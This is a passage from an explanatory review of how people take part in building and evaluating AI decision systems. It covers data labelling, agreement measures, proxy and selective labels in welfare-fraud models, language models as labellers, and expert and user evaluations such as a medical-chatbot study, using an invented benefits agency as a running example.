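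All five groups searched for publications that present an algorithm or a computational method, so none of their samples could include a study that only interviewed caseworkers. The reviews therefore show that people play a small part in algorithm papers, but not that they play a larger part in HCI papers. The groups also judge technical work by a standard that most of its authors never tried to meet.

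### How much HCI papers change

HCI researchers sometimes ask people to question whether the system is aimed at the right thing, a role that almost never appears in the papers above. Moon and Guha describe a study in which Kuo and colleagues used comic strips to discuss an algorithm for homelessness services with caseworkers and unhoused people. Both groups doubted that administrative records were suitable training data, and both questioned the outcome the algorithm used as a proxy. A labeller working through a list of cases could not have raised the second objection, because the outcome is already fixed in the labelling task.

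People can be consulted about a system without having any power over it. In a study that Saxena and colleagues describe, Brown and colleagues held workshops with families in the child welfare system, child-welfare workers and service providers. The participants were uncomfortable with the algorithms and thought the algorithms assessed families by their deficits. The researchers turned these views into recommendations, which an agency was free to ignore.

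The word "participation" can blur this difference. McKee contrasts taking part in an experiment, where people respond to the materials and control little else, with participatory design, whose early Scandinavian practitioners brought union workers into the design of technology. He cites Sloane and colleagues, who distinguish several kinds of participation, including work (such as labelling), consultation and justice. In their terms, the child welfare workshops were consultation. Arnstein, an earlier critic, called participation that does not redistribute power "an empty and frustrating process".

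The interaction in HCI experiments is often simple too. In *Designing AI Support for Human Involvement in AI-assisted Decision Making*, Gomez, Cho and colleagues (2024) reviewed 105 studies, published from 2013 to mid-2023, in which an AI system gives advice and a person makes the final decision. They recorded the order of events in each study and sorted the sequences into seven patterns of interaction. Simple patterns dominated, with little support for anything "truly interactive". In many studies, the person interacted with the AI only by clicking a button.

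These simple designs limit what the person can do. In a concurrent design, she sees the advice together with the case. In a sequential design, she first makes her own judgment, then sees the advice and may revise her answer. Both give her the final word, and so far more control than a labeller has. But each usually allows only what Chiodo and colleagues call an endpoint action, because she can disagree with the advice but can't correct a wrong fact and have the system recalculate. Gomez and colleagues want designers to choose the form of interaction deliberately, which they think few currently do. They don't claim that more interaction is always better.

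Researchers study explanation more than the power to intervene. Gomez and colleagues note that explainable AI, which tries to show people why a model produced its output, makes up a large part of research on human-AI interaction. A typical technique shows which facts about a case contributed most to its score. This could help a caseworker notice a mistake, but Hashky and Ragan point out that such techniques don't reduce bias by themselves, because somebody still has to act on the results. If the caseworker has no authority to change a refusal, an explanation of it is of limited use to her and even less useful to the claimant.

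HCI researchers also seldom test their proposals in real settings. Only two of the 100 papers on bias reported such an evaluation, so at least 48 of the 50 HCI papers reported none. Studies of people who decide real cases were about as rare. Of the four papers that looked closely at end users, two concerned social workers who assess reports of child maltreatment. Both supported keeping those workers able to overrule the algorithm.

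### Why the papers differ

One proposed cause is that the fields have different aims. Hashky and Ragan found that 73% of the papers on robustness (keeping a model reliable on unfamiliar data) came from machine-learning conferences, while 60% of those on fairness came from HCI conferences. The second figure is less surprising than it seems, because nearly two-thirds of the HCI papers came from FAccT, a conference with fairness in its name. Still, a study's aim affects whom it needs to involve. A researcher can show that one method makes fewer errors than another without meeting a caseworker, but she has to meet caseworkers to find out why they ignore a score.

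Shared benchmarks make the first kind of study easier. A benchmark is a public dataset that many researchers use to test their methods under the same conditions, so that they can compare new results with old ones. In 2012 the organisers of a computing contest released a large set of chat logs and invited teams to identify the sexual predators in them. Sixteen teams entered, publications on the subject jumped that year, and researchers were still comparing their results with those entries years later. Grooming, the subject of the contest, accounts for 75% of the papers that Razi and colleagues reviewed, while sexual harassment and abuse account for 12%. They think the contest helps explain the imbalance. The imbalance is suggestive evidence that researchers choose topics that already have a public dataset and earlier results to improve on.

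Benchmark organisers can also decide questions that other people ought to have a say in. The contest's organisers gave extra weight to precision, the share of flagged users who are predators, reasoning that police want to act quickly against the right suspect. A later team, which came first on recall (the share of predators that a system finds) but fifth on precision, argued that recall mattered most because a missed predator stays free to continue. Police officers, parents and wrongly accused users might each weigh the two measures differently.

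The choice can decide which system wins. Researchers often combine precision *P* and recall *R* in a single score:

*F*β = (1 + β²)*PR* / (β²*P* + *R*)

A β below 1 gives more weight to precision, and a β above 1 gives more weight to recall. The organisers used 0.5 for finding predators and 3 for finding the incriminating lines in a chat. In the example of the invented benefits agency, raising the model's threshold increases precision from 58% to 76% but reduces recall from 80% to 60%. The model therefore scores better at the higher threshold when β is 0.5, and at the original threshold when β is 3.

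| Invented agency | Score with β = 0.5 | Score with β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Higher threshold | 0.72 | 0.61 |

The higher threshold is clearly better when β is 0.5 and clearly worse when β is 3. The data can't determine which β or which threshold the agency should use.

Studies with people also cost more and take longer. Hashky and Ragan list the obstacles to testing a system in real use, including coordinating many people, protecting their privacy and overcoming an organisation's resistance to change, but don't quantify them. Still, the history of labelling fits the explanation. According to McKee, researchers used to label data themselves or hire students and professionals, and they turned to crowd workers once online platforms made labelling faster and cheaper. Researchers used far more human labelling when its cost fell. Thousands of later papers can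 also reuse the same labels, whereas a study of how caseworkers respond to a screen may be out of date as soon as someone redesigns the screen.

Another possible explanation is pressure to publish quickly, which Hashky and Ragan assert but don't measure. This pressure can't explain the difference alone, because HCI researchers have careers to worry about too, but it might in combination with benchmarks. Benchmarks give machine-learning researchers a quick test that their field accepts, which HCI researchers often lack.

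The best-supported explanation is that many authors study a model without a particular deployment in mind. Kim and colleagues found that 80% of the cyberbullying papers did not discuss how anyone would use the model in practice. In the review by Razi and colleagues, 86% of the papers produced an algorithm but no working tool. McConvey and colleagues found no literature showing that universities were using dropout models effectively, and the one paper they identified that examined the effect of the resulting interventions found no improvement in retention. Researchers cannot observe reviewers or study appeals if a model is not part of a decision procedure. Leaving staff out of the design may also make deployment less likely, since an agency has less reason to adopt a model that its staff did not help design.

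Constantinides and Quercia (2025), in *AI, Jobs, and the Automation Trap*, look for causes outside universities. They argue that companies favour automation because it cuts costs in the short term, and that most AI patents concern tasks where AI is suited to replacing people rather than working with them. They also cite a finding that AI patents refer to 13.4% of papers from the main HCI conferences, compared with 25% in fields such as computer vision. But patents show what inventors want to protect, so they are weak evidence of why researchers design their studies as they do. A link between companies' priorities and study design is plausible mainly because, as McKee notes, technology companies disproportionately influence AI research through their money and computing power.

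Some of the difference is a sensible division of labour. An engineer who invents a way to make a model's error rates more equal across groups can't know whether a bank, a hospital or a benefits agency will use it. Each would need different reviewers with different powers, so building one workflow into the method would make it less useful to the others. Another team can also check a benchmark result by rerunning the test, which is much harder to do with interviews from one child welfare office in one year. Because HCI researchers attend to local detail, their findings are harder to apply elsewhere, and McKee observes that participatory design places no particular emphasis on generalisable knowledge.

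The division of labour between machine-learning and HCI papers fails when nobody studies how people use the model, and an agency treats a benchmark result as evidence about its whole decision system. The three versions of the invented agency in the previous section use the same model, so they would all get the same score on any benchmark, even though they treat honest claimants differently.

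## Using people to label training data

A benchmark score measures how often a model's answers match the labels, so it can't show whether the labels are right. Wrong labels do more damage in a decision system, because they determine which patterns the model learns to detect.

### From a definition to a set of labels

Suppose a benefits agency wants to label 10,000 old claims as fraudulent or honest. It first has to define "fraudulent". A claimant who misreads a question about savings has given false information but hasn't tried to deceive anyone, and the agency must decide how to label her claim.

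The agency then chooses the labellers. Crowd workers are cheap, and good enough for tasks that need only ordinary knowledge, such as telling a positive product review from a negative one. Other tasks need specialists, who also make mistakes. *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited* (Geiger, Cope and colleagues, 2021) cites an error rate of about 3% to 5% among practising radiologists, which is a reason to have more than one of them label each scan. The agency could also ask people who have claimed benefits to label data. They may know, for example, that a second name on a tenancy can belong to a partner who moved out long ago.

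The choice matters because different people give different answers to the same question. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, cite findings that labellers' backgrounds influence which posts they call offensive and that their political attitudes affect what they label as sexist. (NLP is natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language.)

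The instructions define each label and give examples, especially of borderline cases. Labellers practise on a few cases and get feedback, which often exposes gaps in the instructions while there is still time to fix them. The agency must also decide whether labellers should apply a rule or give their own opinion. In a 2023 paper partly reprinted by Kunilovskaya and colleagues, Haber and colleagues hired 14 people to label online attacks and told them to apply written guidelines rather than their own beliefs. Following guidelines makes labels more consistent, but it leaves most of the judgment to whoever wrote them.

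Several people should label each case, because they are likely to make different mistakes. If five labellers are each wrong about 20% of cases, and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is wrong about only 6%. The vote doesn't correct a mistake they all share, for example if the agency taught all five that a missing bank statement means fraud.

### Measuring agreement

Before combining the labels, the agency should check how far the labellers agree. Suppose two of them label 100 claims.

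| | B says fraud | B says honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A says fraud | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| A says honest | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 80 claims, so the observed agreement is 0.80. Some of that would happen by chance. Each labeller says "fraud" 30% of the time. If they assigned labels at random at those rates, they would both say "fraud" on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of claims and both say "honest" on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%, so chance agreement is 0.58. Cohen's kappa measures how far the labellers got from chance agreement towards perfect agreement:

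κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers have not agreed on a passing score for such measures. Geiger and colleagues noticed that the scores researchers considered acceptable varied widely.

Kappa also depends on how common each label is. If the two labellers had agreed on 5 frauds and 75 honest claims, and their 20 disagreements had again been split evenly, their agreement would still be 0.80 but kappa would be about 0.22. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found an extreme case when labelling research papers. Their labellers agreed 89% of the time on whether a paper gave its annotators' nation of origin, but Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure that can handle more than two labellers, was slightly below zero because hardly any papers gave it. They attributed the negative value to sparse data. Geiger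 and colleagues advise against relying on alpha when one answer is much more common than the others.

For fraud, though, a low kappa is a useful warning. In the example with 5 agreed frauds, 25 claims were called fraudulent by at least one labeller, but only a fifth of those by both. An agency that looked only at the 80% agreement rate would miss this.

Even perfect agreement doesn't show that the labels are correct. Two caseworkers with the same prejudice would get an excellent kappa.

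### What a majority vote removes

Suppose five people label a post as a threat or not, and three say no while two say yes. If the training data records only the majority vote, the post is labelled "no", just as it would be if all five had said no. This does no harm if the two were careless, but they may be the only labellers from the group the post is aimed at, and they may recognise as a threat what the others take for a joke. If the other three outvote them on 200 such posts, all 200 threats will be labelled harmless, and the model will learn to leave similar posts up.

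People who label the same item often disagree. Haber and colleagues had three people label each of 15,000 comments, and all three agreed on whether the comment contained an attack in only 49.4% of cases. A majority vote would discard one judgment on each of the other 7,590 comments, about one in six of all judgments collected.

Discussion among labellers can preserve some information that a majority vote would discard. When Geiger and colleagues labelled research papers, most disagreements arose because someone had noticed a detail that others had missed. In one sample row they print, three labellers answered yes and one answered no, and the final label was no.

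The agency could also record the split as a soft label, such as "40% threat", so that the model learns which cases are disputed. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found soft labels in fewer than 1% of labelling tasks and majority votes in 12% to 14%. In about three-quarters of tasks, the researchers who ran them described no way of resolving disagreements, though some of those tasks had only one labeller per item. Even with soft labels, somebody has to decide what the system does with a post that 40% of labellers consider a threat.

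### Letting the software choose what to label

Active learning saves labelling work by having software choose which cases people label. An engineer trains a first model on a few labelled claims and uses it to score the unlabelled ones. The software picks a small batch, a person labels it, and the engineer retrains the model. They repeat this until the model is good enough or the budget runs out.

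The usual way to pick cases is uncertainty sampling, which selects those the model is least sure of. If *p* is the model's estimated probability of fraud, one measure of its uncertainty is 1 − max(*p*, 1 − *p*). Three claims with *p* of 0.03, 0.48 and 0.91 have uncertainties of 0.03, 0.48 and 0.09, so the second goes to the labeller.

Romberg, Schröder and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP*, surveyed 144 people in the field and collected details of 33 recent projects with human labellers. The dominant method was uncertainty sampling, which selects the cases the model is least certain about, and 39% of the projects stopped when the budget ran out. Of the 33 respondents who described these projects, 28 would use active learning again. Enthusiasts are probably over-represented, because the survey team had emailed 601 co-authors of papers on active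 learning. Users reported hard cases as an obstacle more than any other, which makes sense because a case that is hard for the model will often be hard for a person too.

Uncertainty sampling works badly when a model is confident and wrong. If the first few labels led the model to treat claimants with foreign bank accounts as nearly always fraudsters, it would score their claims close to 1, and the software would rarely send them to a labeller who could correct the mistake. Adding some randomly chosen claims to each batch would help.

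Researchers often call active learning "human-in-the-loop" because a person supplies labels in every round of training. Kunilovskaya and colleagues used the phrase as one of their 34 search terms for finding papers with human labelling. But the labeller usually works on claims that the agency decided months ago, and her labels change nothing for those claimants. In Baum and Laux's terms, she may be a gate in the training process, but she has no role in the live decision, and the finished system can refuse a new claim without her.

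### When the label stands in for the truth

Many agencies use whatever their staff recorded at the time as labels, rather than asking people to label old cases. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses *Y*\* for what the decision-maker cares about and *Y* for the recorded stand-in that the model learns to predict. For example, *Y*\* might be a patient's medical need and *Y* the cost of her care.

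A label can differ greatly from what it is meant to measure. Geiger and colleagues describe an American system that used the cost of patients' care to measure how ill they were. Black patients had historically had less access to care, so they could be seriously ill and still have low costs, and the model was biased against them. Guerdan and colleagues point out that treatment can also make cost a poor measure of need, because enrolling a patient in a programme may raise her costs while improving her health.

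Data scientists choose what a model should predict partly for convenience. *Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, 2025) reports interviews with 15 data scientists in education and healthcare about how they choose this target. They wanted it to be valid, but also simple, predictable, portable and affordable, and they sometimes switched to another target when the first proved hard to predict. Switching can raise a model's score simply because the new target is easier to predict.

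In fraud detection, the label may record only that somebody suspected fraud. UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*, which covers a report by the UK's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, describes the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) advances model as trained on "historical claimant data and fraud referrals". The department's own record instead lists the outcomes of past requests as the training data. A refusal is at least somewhat better evidence of fraud than a referral, which is an allegation. DWP withholds its description of the training data, so an outsider can't tell what happened to the label when a claimant won an appeal.

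Suppose the invented agency has two groups of claimants with the same amount of fraud. Its caseworkers catch every fraudster, but they also wrongly record fraud for 1% of honest people in group A and 4% in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| All claims | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Fraudulent claims | 500 | 500 |
| Honest claims recorded as fraudulent | 95 | 380 |
| Claims labelled fraudulent | 595 | 880 |

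A model that learned these labels perfectly would rate group B as about 1.5 times as risky as group A. Engineers who tested it on other files labeled by the same caseworkers would find nothing wrong.

The department's fairness test, which compares referrals with refusals, is open to the same error. DWP found that both rates were higher for claimants under 35 than for those aged 35 to 44, and treated this consistency as a good sign. Both rates would be higher if younger claimants' requests were more often fraudulent, but also if staff had long been too suspicious of younger claimants and the model had learned this from them.

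A model can still do better than the individual people who supplied its labels, since one caseworker's random mistakes partly cancel another's. Averaging can't remove mistakes that caseworkers share, however. *Researchworthiness*, the Municipality of Amsterdam's register entry for the smart check, describes the model as better than a staff member at judging which applications merit investigation. But the labels came from past investigations, and the city admitted that its labelling was open to subjective interpretation, according to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that analysed the model. In the pilot, the chance of finding an application that deserved investigation barely changed from the old process, though the labels may not be the reason.

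Agencies also tend to have labels only for the people they chose to examine, which *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) calls the selective labels problem. Lighthouse Reports obtained Rotterdam's welfare fraud model and its code, and found that the city had trained the model on people it had already investigated. The label "yes fraud" covered accidental breaches of the rules as well as deliberate ones. The city built a new model every year from the latest investigations, according to the Municipality of Rotterdam's *Reexamining benefit recipients*, so each model helped to choose the people used to train the next one. Rotterdam stopped using the system at the start of 2022.

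People whom an agency has investigated often differ from applicants as a whole. More than half of Amsterdam's training cases were labeled "investigation worthy", but staff had flagged only about 7% of people in practice. Suppose that exactly half of the training cases and 7% of live applications deserve investigation, and that nothing else differs. The city's threshold score of 0.56 corresponds to odds of 0.56/0.44, or about 1.27. Multiplying these by the live odds of 0.07/0.93 gives odds of 0.096, so a live application at the threshold would have about a 9% chance of deserving investigation. This calculation is simplified, but Lighthouse Reports also concluded that the pilot's threshold was probably too low.

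Engineers can partly correct for this by giving more weight to the types of claims the agency rarely examines. If staff examine one in twenty claims of some type, each examined claim counts twenty times. The method fails for any type they never examine, which is a good reason to check some claims at random. But staff can still mislabel the claims they check at random.

### What papers disclose about labellers

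Judging a set of labels requires knowing who made them and how. Researchers used to disclose very little of this. Geiger and colleagues examined 200 papers from 2013 to 2018 across many disciplines, and 45 appeared to include original human labelling. Nineteen of these gave no information about who the labellers were. Seven gave any details of the labellers' training. Six reported that more than one person had labelled each item, and three of those gave a measure of agreement.

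Kunilovskaya and colleagues used a language model to extract details of 2,667 labelling tasks from 1,603 language research papers from 2018 to 2025. Researchers reported how they recruited labellers for 90.4% of tasks, but described labellers' training for only 18.7% and their language proficiency for 24.0%. They released usable guidelines for 34.1%. They reported labellers' expertise for 86.5%, but that figure includes tasks that the language model judged to need no special knowledge.

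| Share of labelling tasks | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers did the labelling | 46.7% | 25.0% |
| Labellers had high expertise | 19.2% | 37.2% |
| Guidelines released | 20.1% | 39.8% |
| Training described | 12.9% | 21.0% |
| Pay, or lack of it, reported | 37.5% | 63.3% |
| Number of labellers per item reported | 68.9% | 63.2% |
| Labellers' gender reported | 1.0% | 8.3% |

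Most of these figures improved. In 2022 the main language-research conferences introduced a checklist covering such details, but reporting had already been rising and then levelled off, so there is little sign that the checklist caused the improvement. The search terms favoured papers that mention human labelling prominently, which may overstate how open the field is. But researchers may also have trained their labellers without mentioning it.

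The two studies sampled different fields, so their numbers can't show whether disclosure improved after the period that Geiger and colleagues covered. Either way, an agency that buys a model trained on public data may be unable to find out who decided what counted as abuse or fraud.

### Language models as labellers

Many teams now have a language model do the labelling, and the saving can be large. Kunilovskaya and colleagues spent about €6,300 of staff time labelling 41 papers, or roughly €150 each. Having Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro extract the same information from 1,603 papers cost €8,300, or about €5 each. (At least two people labelled each of the 41 and the team then settled their disagreements, so the manual work was unusually careful.)

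The model matched the team's settled labels 79.9% of the time, while two people working separately matched each other 79.2% of the time. The model matched individual people's first answers only 74.8% of the time, although its chance-corrected agreement was still about as good as that between people. It had more trouble with some questions, such as who had done the labelling, where it matched the settled answer in 59% of tasks and two people agreed in 66%.

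How well language models label data also depends on the kind of judgment. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026) cites studies in which language models matched or beat crowd workers at recognising emotions or a writer's stance. It also cites evidence that models do worse on hate speech and sarcasm, where context matters more, and that small changes to the prompt can change the labels.

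High accuracy doesn't guarantee sound conclusions. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that even a few wrong labels can distort later statistics. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), a large replication study, found that labels from language models led to wrong statistical conclusions in 31% to 50% of cases. For instance, an analyst might conclude that caseworkers' notes are more hostile toward one group when they aren't. In the study, 100 human labels protected better against such false findings than sophisticated corrections to the models' labels. Newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes, but 100 human labels are cheap enough to be worth collecting anyway.

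Cheap labels are also easier to manipulate. An analyst can try different prompts until she gets the results she wants, whereas hiring people to label the data repeatedly costs too much to be practical on a large scale.

An agency that replaces its human labellers with a language model loses their differences of opinion. If the model is run five times and makes the same mistakes on 20% of cases each time, a majority vote is still wrong 20% of the time. With five people who each made mistakes independently at that rate, the majority would be wrong about 6% of the time. A language model labelling an old benefits file also has only what the caseworker wrote in it. If she recorded an honest mistake as deliberate deception and left out the claimant's explanation, even a more capable model can't recover that explanation from the file.

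Labelling with a model also makes it easier to change a definition, a benefit that gets less attention than the saving. If the agency later decides that honest mistakes shouldn't count as fraud, a model can quickly relabel all 10,000 files while people check a sample. If people had to relabel every file, the agency would be tempted to keep the old definition.

### What a labeller can do about a harmful decision

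A labeller can improve future decisions by labelling difficult cases carefully and, if the agency allows it, answering "can't tell" instead of guessing. She may do more good by pointing out that the form has no way to record an honest mistake, because correcting the form could change thousands of labels at once. Her influence depends on whether somebody will change the form and retrain the model.

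A labeller has no power over a live claim. She can't stop a refusal, change the threshold or reopen a file. A caseworker whose decisions later become training data does have power over live claims, but that power comes from reviewing them.

Suppose a labeller finds that one of the 10,000 old claims labelled fraudulent came from an honest woman whom the agency refused to pay two years ago. Correcting the label gives the next model one fewer bad example to learn from, but the woman will remain unpaid unless the labeller can report the case to someone with authority to reopen it.

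## Using experts and users to evaluate the system

A model can reproduce its labels perfectly and still do harm once staff use it. An agency can learn more by asking experts to grade the model's outputs, watching people use it in an experiment, or running a trial in the workplace. These methods are all closer to real use than a score on held-out data, but they cost more.

### Four kinds of evaluation

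Suppose the invented benefits agency adds a language model that reads each flagged file, summarises it for a caseworker and recommends whether to pay the claim.

| Evaluation | What it measures | Main cost | Harmful decisions it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on held-out data | How often the recommendation matches the label | Little, once the labels exist | Refusals that match a wrong label |
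| Experts grading outputs | Whether the summaries are accurate, complete and safe | Specialists' time | Refusals by a caseworker who misreads a good summary |
| Experiment with users | What people decide with and without the model | Writing realistic cases and recruiting people | Mistakes that come from a full queue or from habits formed over months |
| Workplace trial | What happens to staff and claimants | Months of work and the cooperation of managers | Rare harms, and harms that nobody records |

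Tests on held-out data, expert reviews, experiments and workplace trials could all miss the same mistake. Suppose an honest claimant's bank account holds her mother's savings, and she has explained this in a letter. If the caseworker who labelled her file overlooked the letter and recorded fraud, "refuse" counts as the right answer on held-out data. Experts would notice that the summary leaves out her explanation only if they read the whole file. In an experiment, a caseworker with half an hour for each file would probably find the letter, but might miss it on a normal day with 30 files to clear. A workplace trial that counted successful appeals would miss the mistake if the claimant never appealed.

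Small samples also miss rare errors. If experts grade *n* randomly chosen outputs and find no serious error, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. For 170 outputs that is 1.8%, or about 120 of the agency's 6,850 flagged claims a year. To rule out a rate above 0.1%, the experts would need to grade about 3,000 outputs without finding a serious error.

### How to run an expert evaluation

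The agency starts by choosing cases. It should draw most of them at random from recent flagged claims, because staff who pick cases by hand may pick the clear ones. It can add cases from groups that a mistake would harm most, such as people with no savings, as long as it gives those cases less weight when it estimates the overall error rate.

The judges shouldn't know where each output came from. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists assessed real cases with or without an experimental AI system, and subspecialists then graded the assessments without knowing which doctors had used it. The benefits agency could mix the model's summaries with summaries by caseworkers, all in the same format. Judges may still recognise a model's prose, so the agency could ask them afterwards to guess the source of each summary. Judges should also read the file and decide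 the claim themselves before they see the recommendation, or it may influence their decision.

At least two people with the right knowledge should grade each output. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated answers from three language models to patients' questions. The physicians' ratings differed clearly between models, while the laypeople rated all three favourably. Laypeople also found ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians rated them as more accurate and complete. The agency therefore needs benefits specialists to judge whether a summary is right, but it should ask claimants whether they can follow a refusal letter.

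The judges work from a rubric, a list of the qualities to grade with a description of each score. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviewed 71 studies and found six recurring qualities: accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity, safety and consistency. Definitions varied a lot, and many researchers wrote their own rubrics. For the benefits agency, "complete" might mean that the summary mentions every explanation the claimant has given. Judges should score each quality separately. A summary that leaves out the letter about the mother's savings might get 5 for clarity and 1 for completeness, and averaging these to 3 would hide how dangerous the summary is.

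As in labelling, the judges first grade a practice batch separately. The agency then checks how closely the judges agree on each quality and rewrites any part of the rubric that they interpreted differently.

The agency also needs a rule for disagreements. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in Kenyan clinics that used a panel of six family physicians. Two of them judged each possible treatment failure separately and discussed any difference, and a third decided if they still disagreed. The agency should keep the original scores, because an average or a majority vote can hide a lone warning. When specialists go on disagreeing about whether to refuse a claim, the benefit rules may be unclear, and a better model won't help with that.

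Before the grading starts, the agency should decide what result would stop the launch. Otherwise a manager with a deadline can usually find a reason to call the result good enough.

### What published evaluations leave out

Few published evaluations describe all these steps. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) read 284 papers from language-research conferences in 2024 and 2025 in which people judged long pieces of generated text. They checked each paper for 20 details that another team would need to interpret or repeat the evaluation. They expected most papers to report 15 or 16 of these, since some don't apply to every study, but the median was seven.

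| Detail | Share of papers reporting it |
|---|---|
| Qualities judged | 98% |
| Number of outputs judged | 85% |
| Number of judges | 77% |
| Instructions to the judges | About 50% |
| Agreement between judges | 46% |
| How the researchers settled disagreements | About 30% |
| Steps to ensure the quality of the judgments | 22% |
| Limitations of the human evaluation | 19% |
| Statistical measures | 9% |

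No paper calculated in advance how many outputs it would need to evaluate. The papers evaluated between 10 and 23,040 outputs, with a median of 170, and most often used three judges. Among papers that gave some information about the judges, half used experts, 31% used students and 13% used the paper's own authors, who have an interest in the result and may recognise their own system's outputs.

Mei and colleagues counted a detail as reported if a paper mentioned it at all, so the table makes the papers' reporting look more thorough than it was. The percentages are also approximate, because the team's readers agreed only moderately in a test on five papers (a kappa of about 0.5 on yes-or-no questions).

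Human evaluation is also becoming less common. Mei and colleagues found that 66% of papers on generating long text included it in 2024, but only 43% in 2025. Half of the papers they read closely used a language model as a judge. This can work if people first check that the model's judgments match their own, but a fifth of those papers used the model to judge qualities that no person evaluated.

*SPHERE* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) provides a one-page card for planning and recording an evaluation. Researchers use it to record what they are evaluating, how, with whom, over what period, and how they know the evaluation is sound. The benefits agency might write that it is testing caseworkers' decisions with the summaries, in an experiment that compares them with decisions made without the summaries. The experiment would involve 40 of its own caseworkers in two-hour sessions, using files that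 two appeal officers have decided separately. Readers could see from this card that the evaluation does not cover what happens after six months.

Ma and colleagues used the card to review 39 systems in which people work with a language model. Twenty of the 21 HCI papers tested how the system performed on a task outside the model, compared with 10 of the 18 language-research papers. Only five studies had more than 30 participants, and only two of the 39 systems (about 5%) went into everyday use as part of the study, though Hashky and Ragan found an even lower share, 2%, among papers on reducing bias. Two researchers who filled in the card for their own papers said afterwards that they would add a longer trial in real use. This is weak evidence that the card changes behaviour, and Ma and colleagues warn that busy researchers may fill it in just as a formality.

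### Testing the model or the person who uses it

Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2025), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, argue that researchers often evaluate the wrong thing because they misdescribe who is in control. They use "human-in-the-loop" only for systems in which the AI drives the decision and people supply labels, corrections or advice, as when viewers give feedback to a video recommender. They call a system "AI-in-the-loop" when a person decides and the AI helps. In their example, a physician prescribes oral steroids to a diabetic patient with a knee injury, and the AI suggests that she reconsider because of the diabetes. She may change the prescription or reply that relieving the pain matters more. Baum and Laux would put this physician in the loop, since no prescription goes out without her, so the two pairs of terms classify systems differently.

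Natarajan and colleagues point out that the physician would be treating the knee even if the AI didn't exist. To find out whether the AI is useful, an evaluator has to compare her decisions, and preferably her patients' health, with and without it. The model's accuracy is still worth knowing, but it doesn't show whether the AI is useful to her.

A simple calculation shows how far apart the two can be. When a caseworker has to choose between paying and refusing, she is right if she follows correct advice or overrules wrong advice. If the model is right with probability *m*, she follows correct advice with probability *f*, and she overrules wrong advice with probability *c*, then she is right with probability

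*mf* + (1 − *m*)*c*

Suppose one model is right 90% of the time, but caseworkers follow its correct advice only 80% of the time and catch half of its mistakes. They decide 77% of claims correctly, which is worse than the model alone. A second model is right only 85% of the time, but it cites the page of the file that supports its advice, and caseworkers follow its correct advice 95% of the time. If they again catch half the mistakes, they decide 88% of claims correctly, so an agency that compared only the models' accuracy would buy the one that leads to worse decisions.

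The line between the two kinds of system is less clear than Natarajan and colleagues' terms suggest. They list fraud detection as a task to automate, with the AI flagging transactions and people confirming them. But caseworkers refused fraudulent claims long before there were models, so the decision to refuse looks more like the physician's. Natarajan and colleagues partly answer this by saying that the AI's narrow tasks can sit within wider decisions made by people. On that view, the agency should evaluate how well the model flags fraud and how well caseworkers decide which claims to refuse.

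### An experiment with members of the public

*Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* is a position paper and reports no experiment. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) report an experiment with large language models (LLMs) that tests the position paper's central claim. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-point scale from looking after yourself at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who hadn't seen those answers, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

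Bean and colleagues then recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The fourth could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most chose a search engine or a trusted website. Participants chose a level of care and named the conditions they had considered, giving 600 responses per group. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

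| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The people without a model did about as well as those with one at judging the level of care, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

Information was lost in both directions during the conversations. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of them, well below the 95% they reached when given the full scenario. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 participants left out important facts in their first message, and only seven of those mentioned further symptoms later. Participants also failed to pick out the right suggestions. The models offered 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, about a third of them correct, and participants' final lists were hardly more accurate.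 The models' advice was also inconsistent. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The gap on conditions may be overstated, because an answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, so a model that listed more conditions had more chances to be right. The level of care is a fairer comparison, since everyone had to choose one of five. The gap there was about 12 percentage points or more, though for Llama 3 alone it wasn't statistically significant. The participants were also imagining the symptoms, and someone with a real headache might describe it better, or panic and describe it worse.

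Cheaper tests without human users would not have revealed the problem. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on medical exam questions about a condition while people using the model scored below 20% on the matching scenario. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients did better than real people, and their success at naming conditions in each scenario was unrelated to real people's success. Paying the 1,298 participants £2.25 each cost only about £2,900, although the doctors' and researchers' time must have cost far more.

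### Results with newer models

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024. Models have improved greatly since then, but the researchers say it's unclear whether the improvement will carry over to real users.

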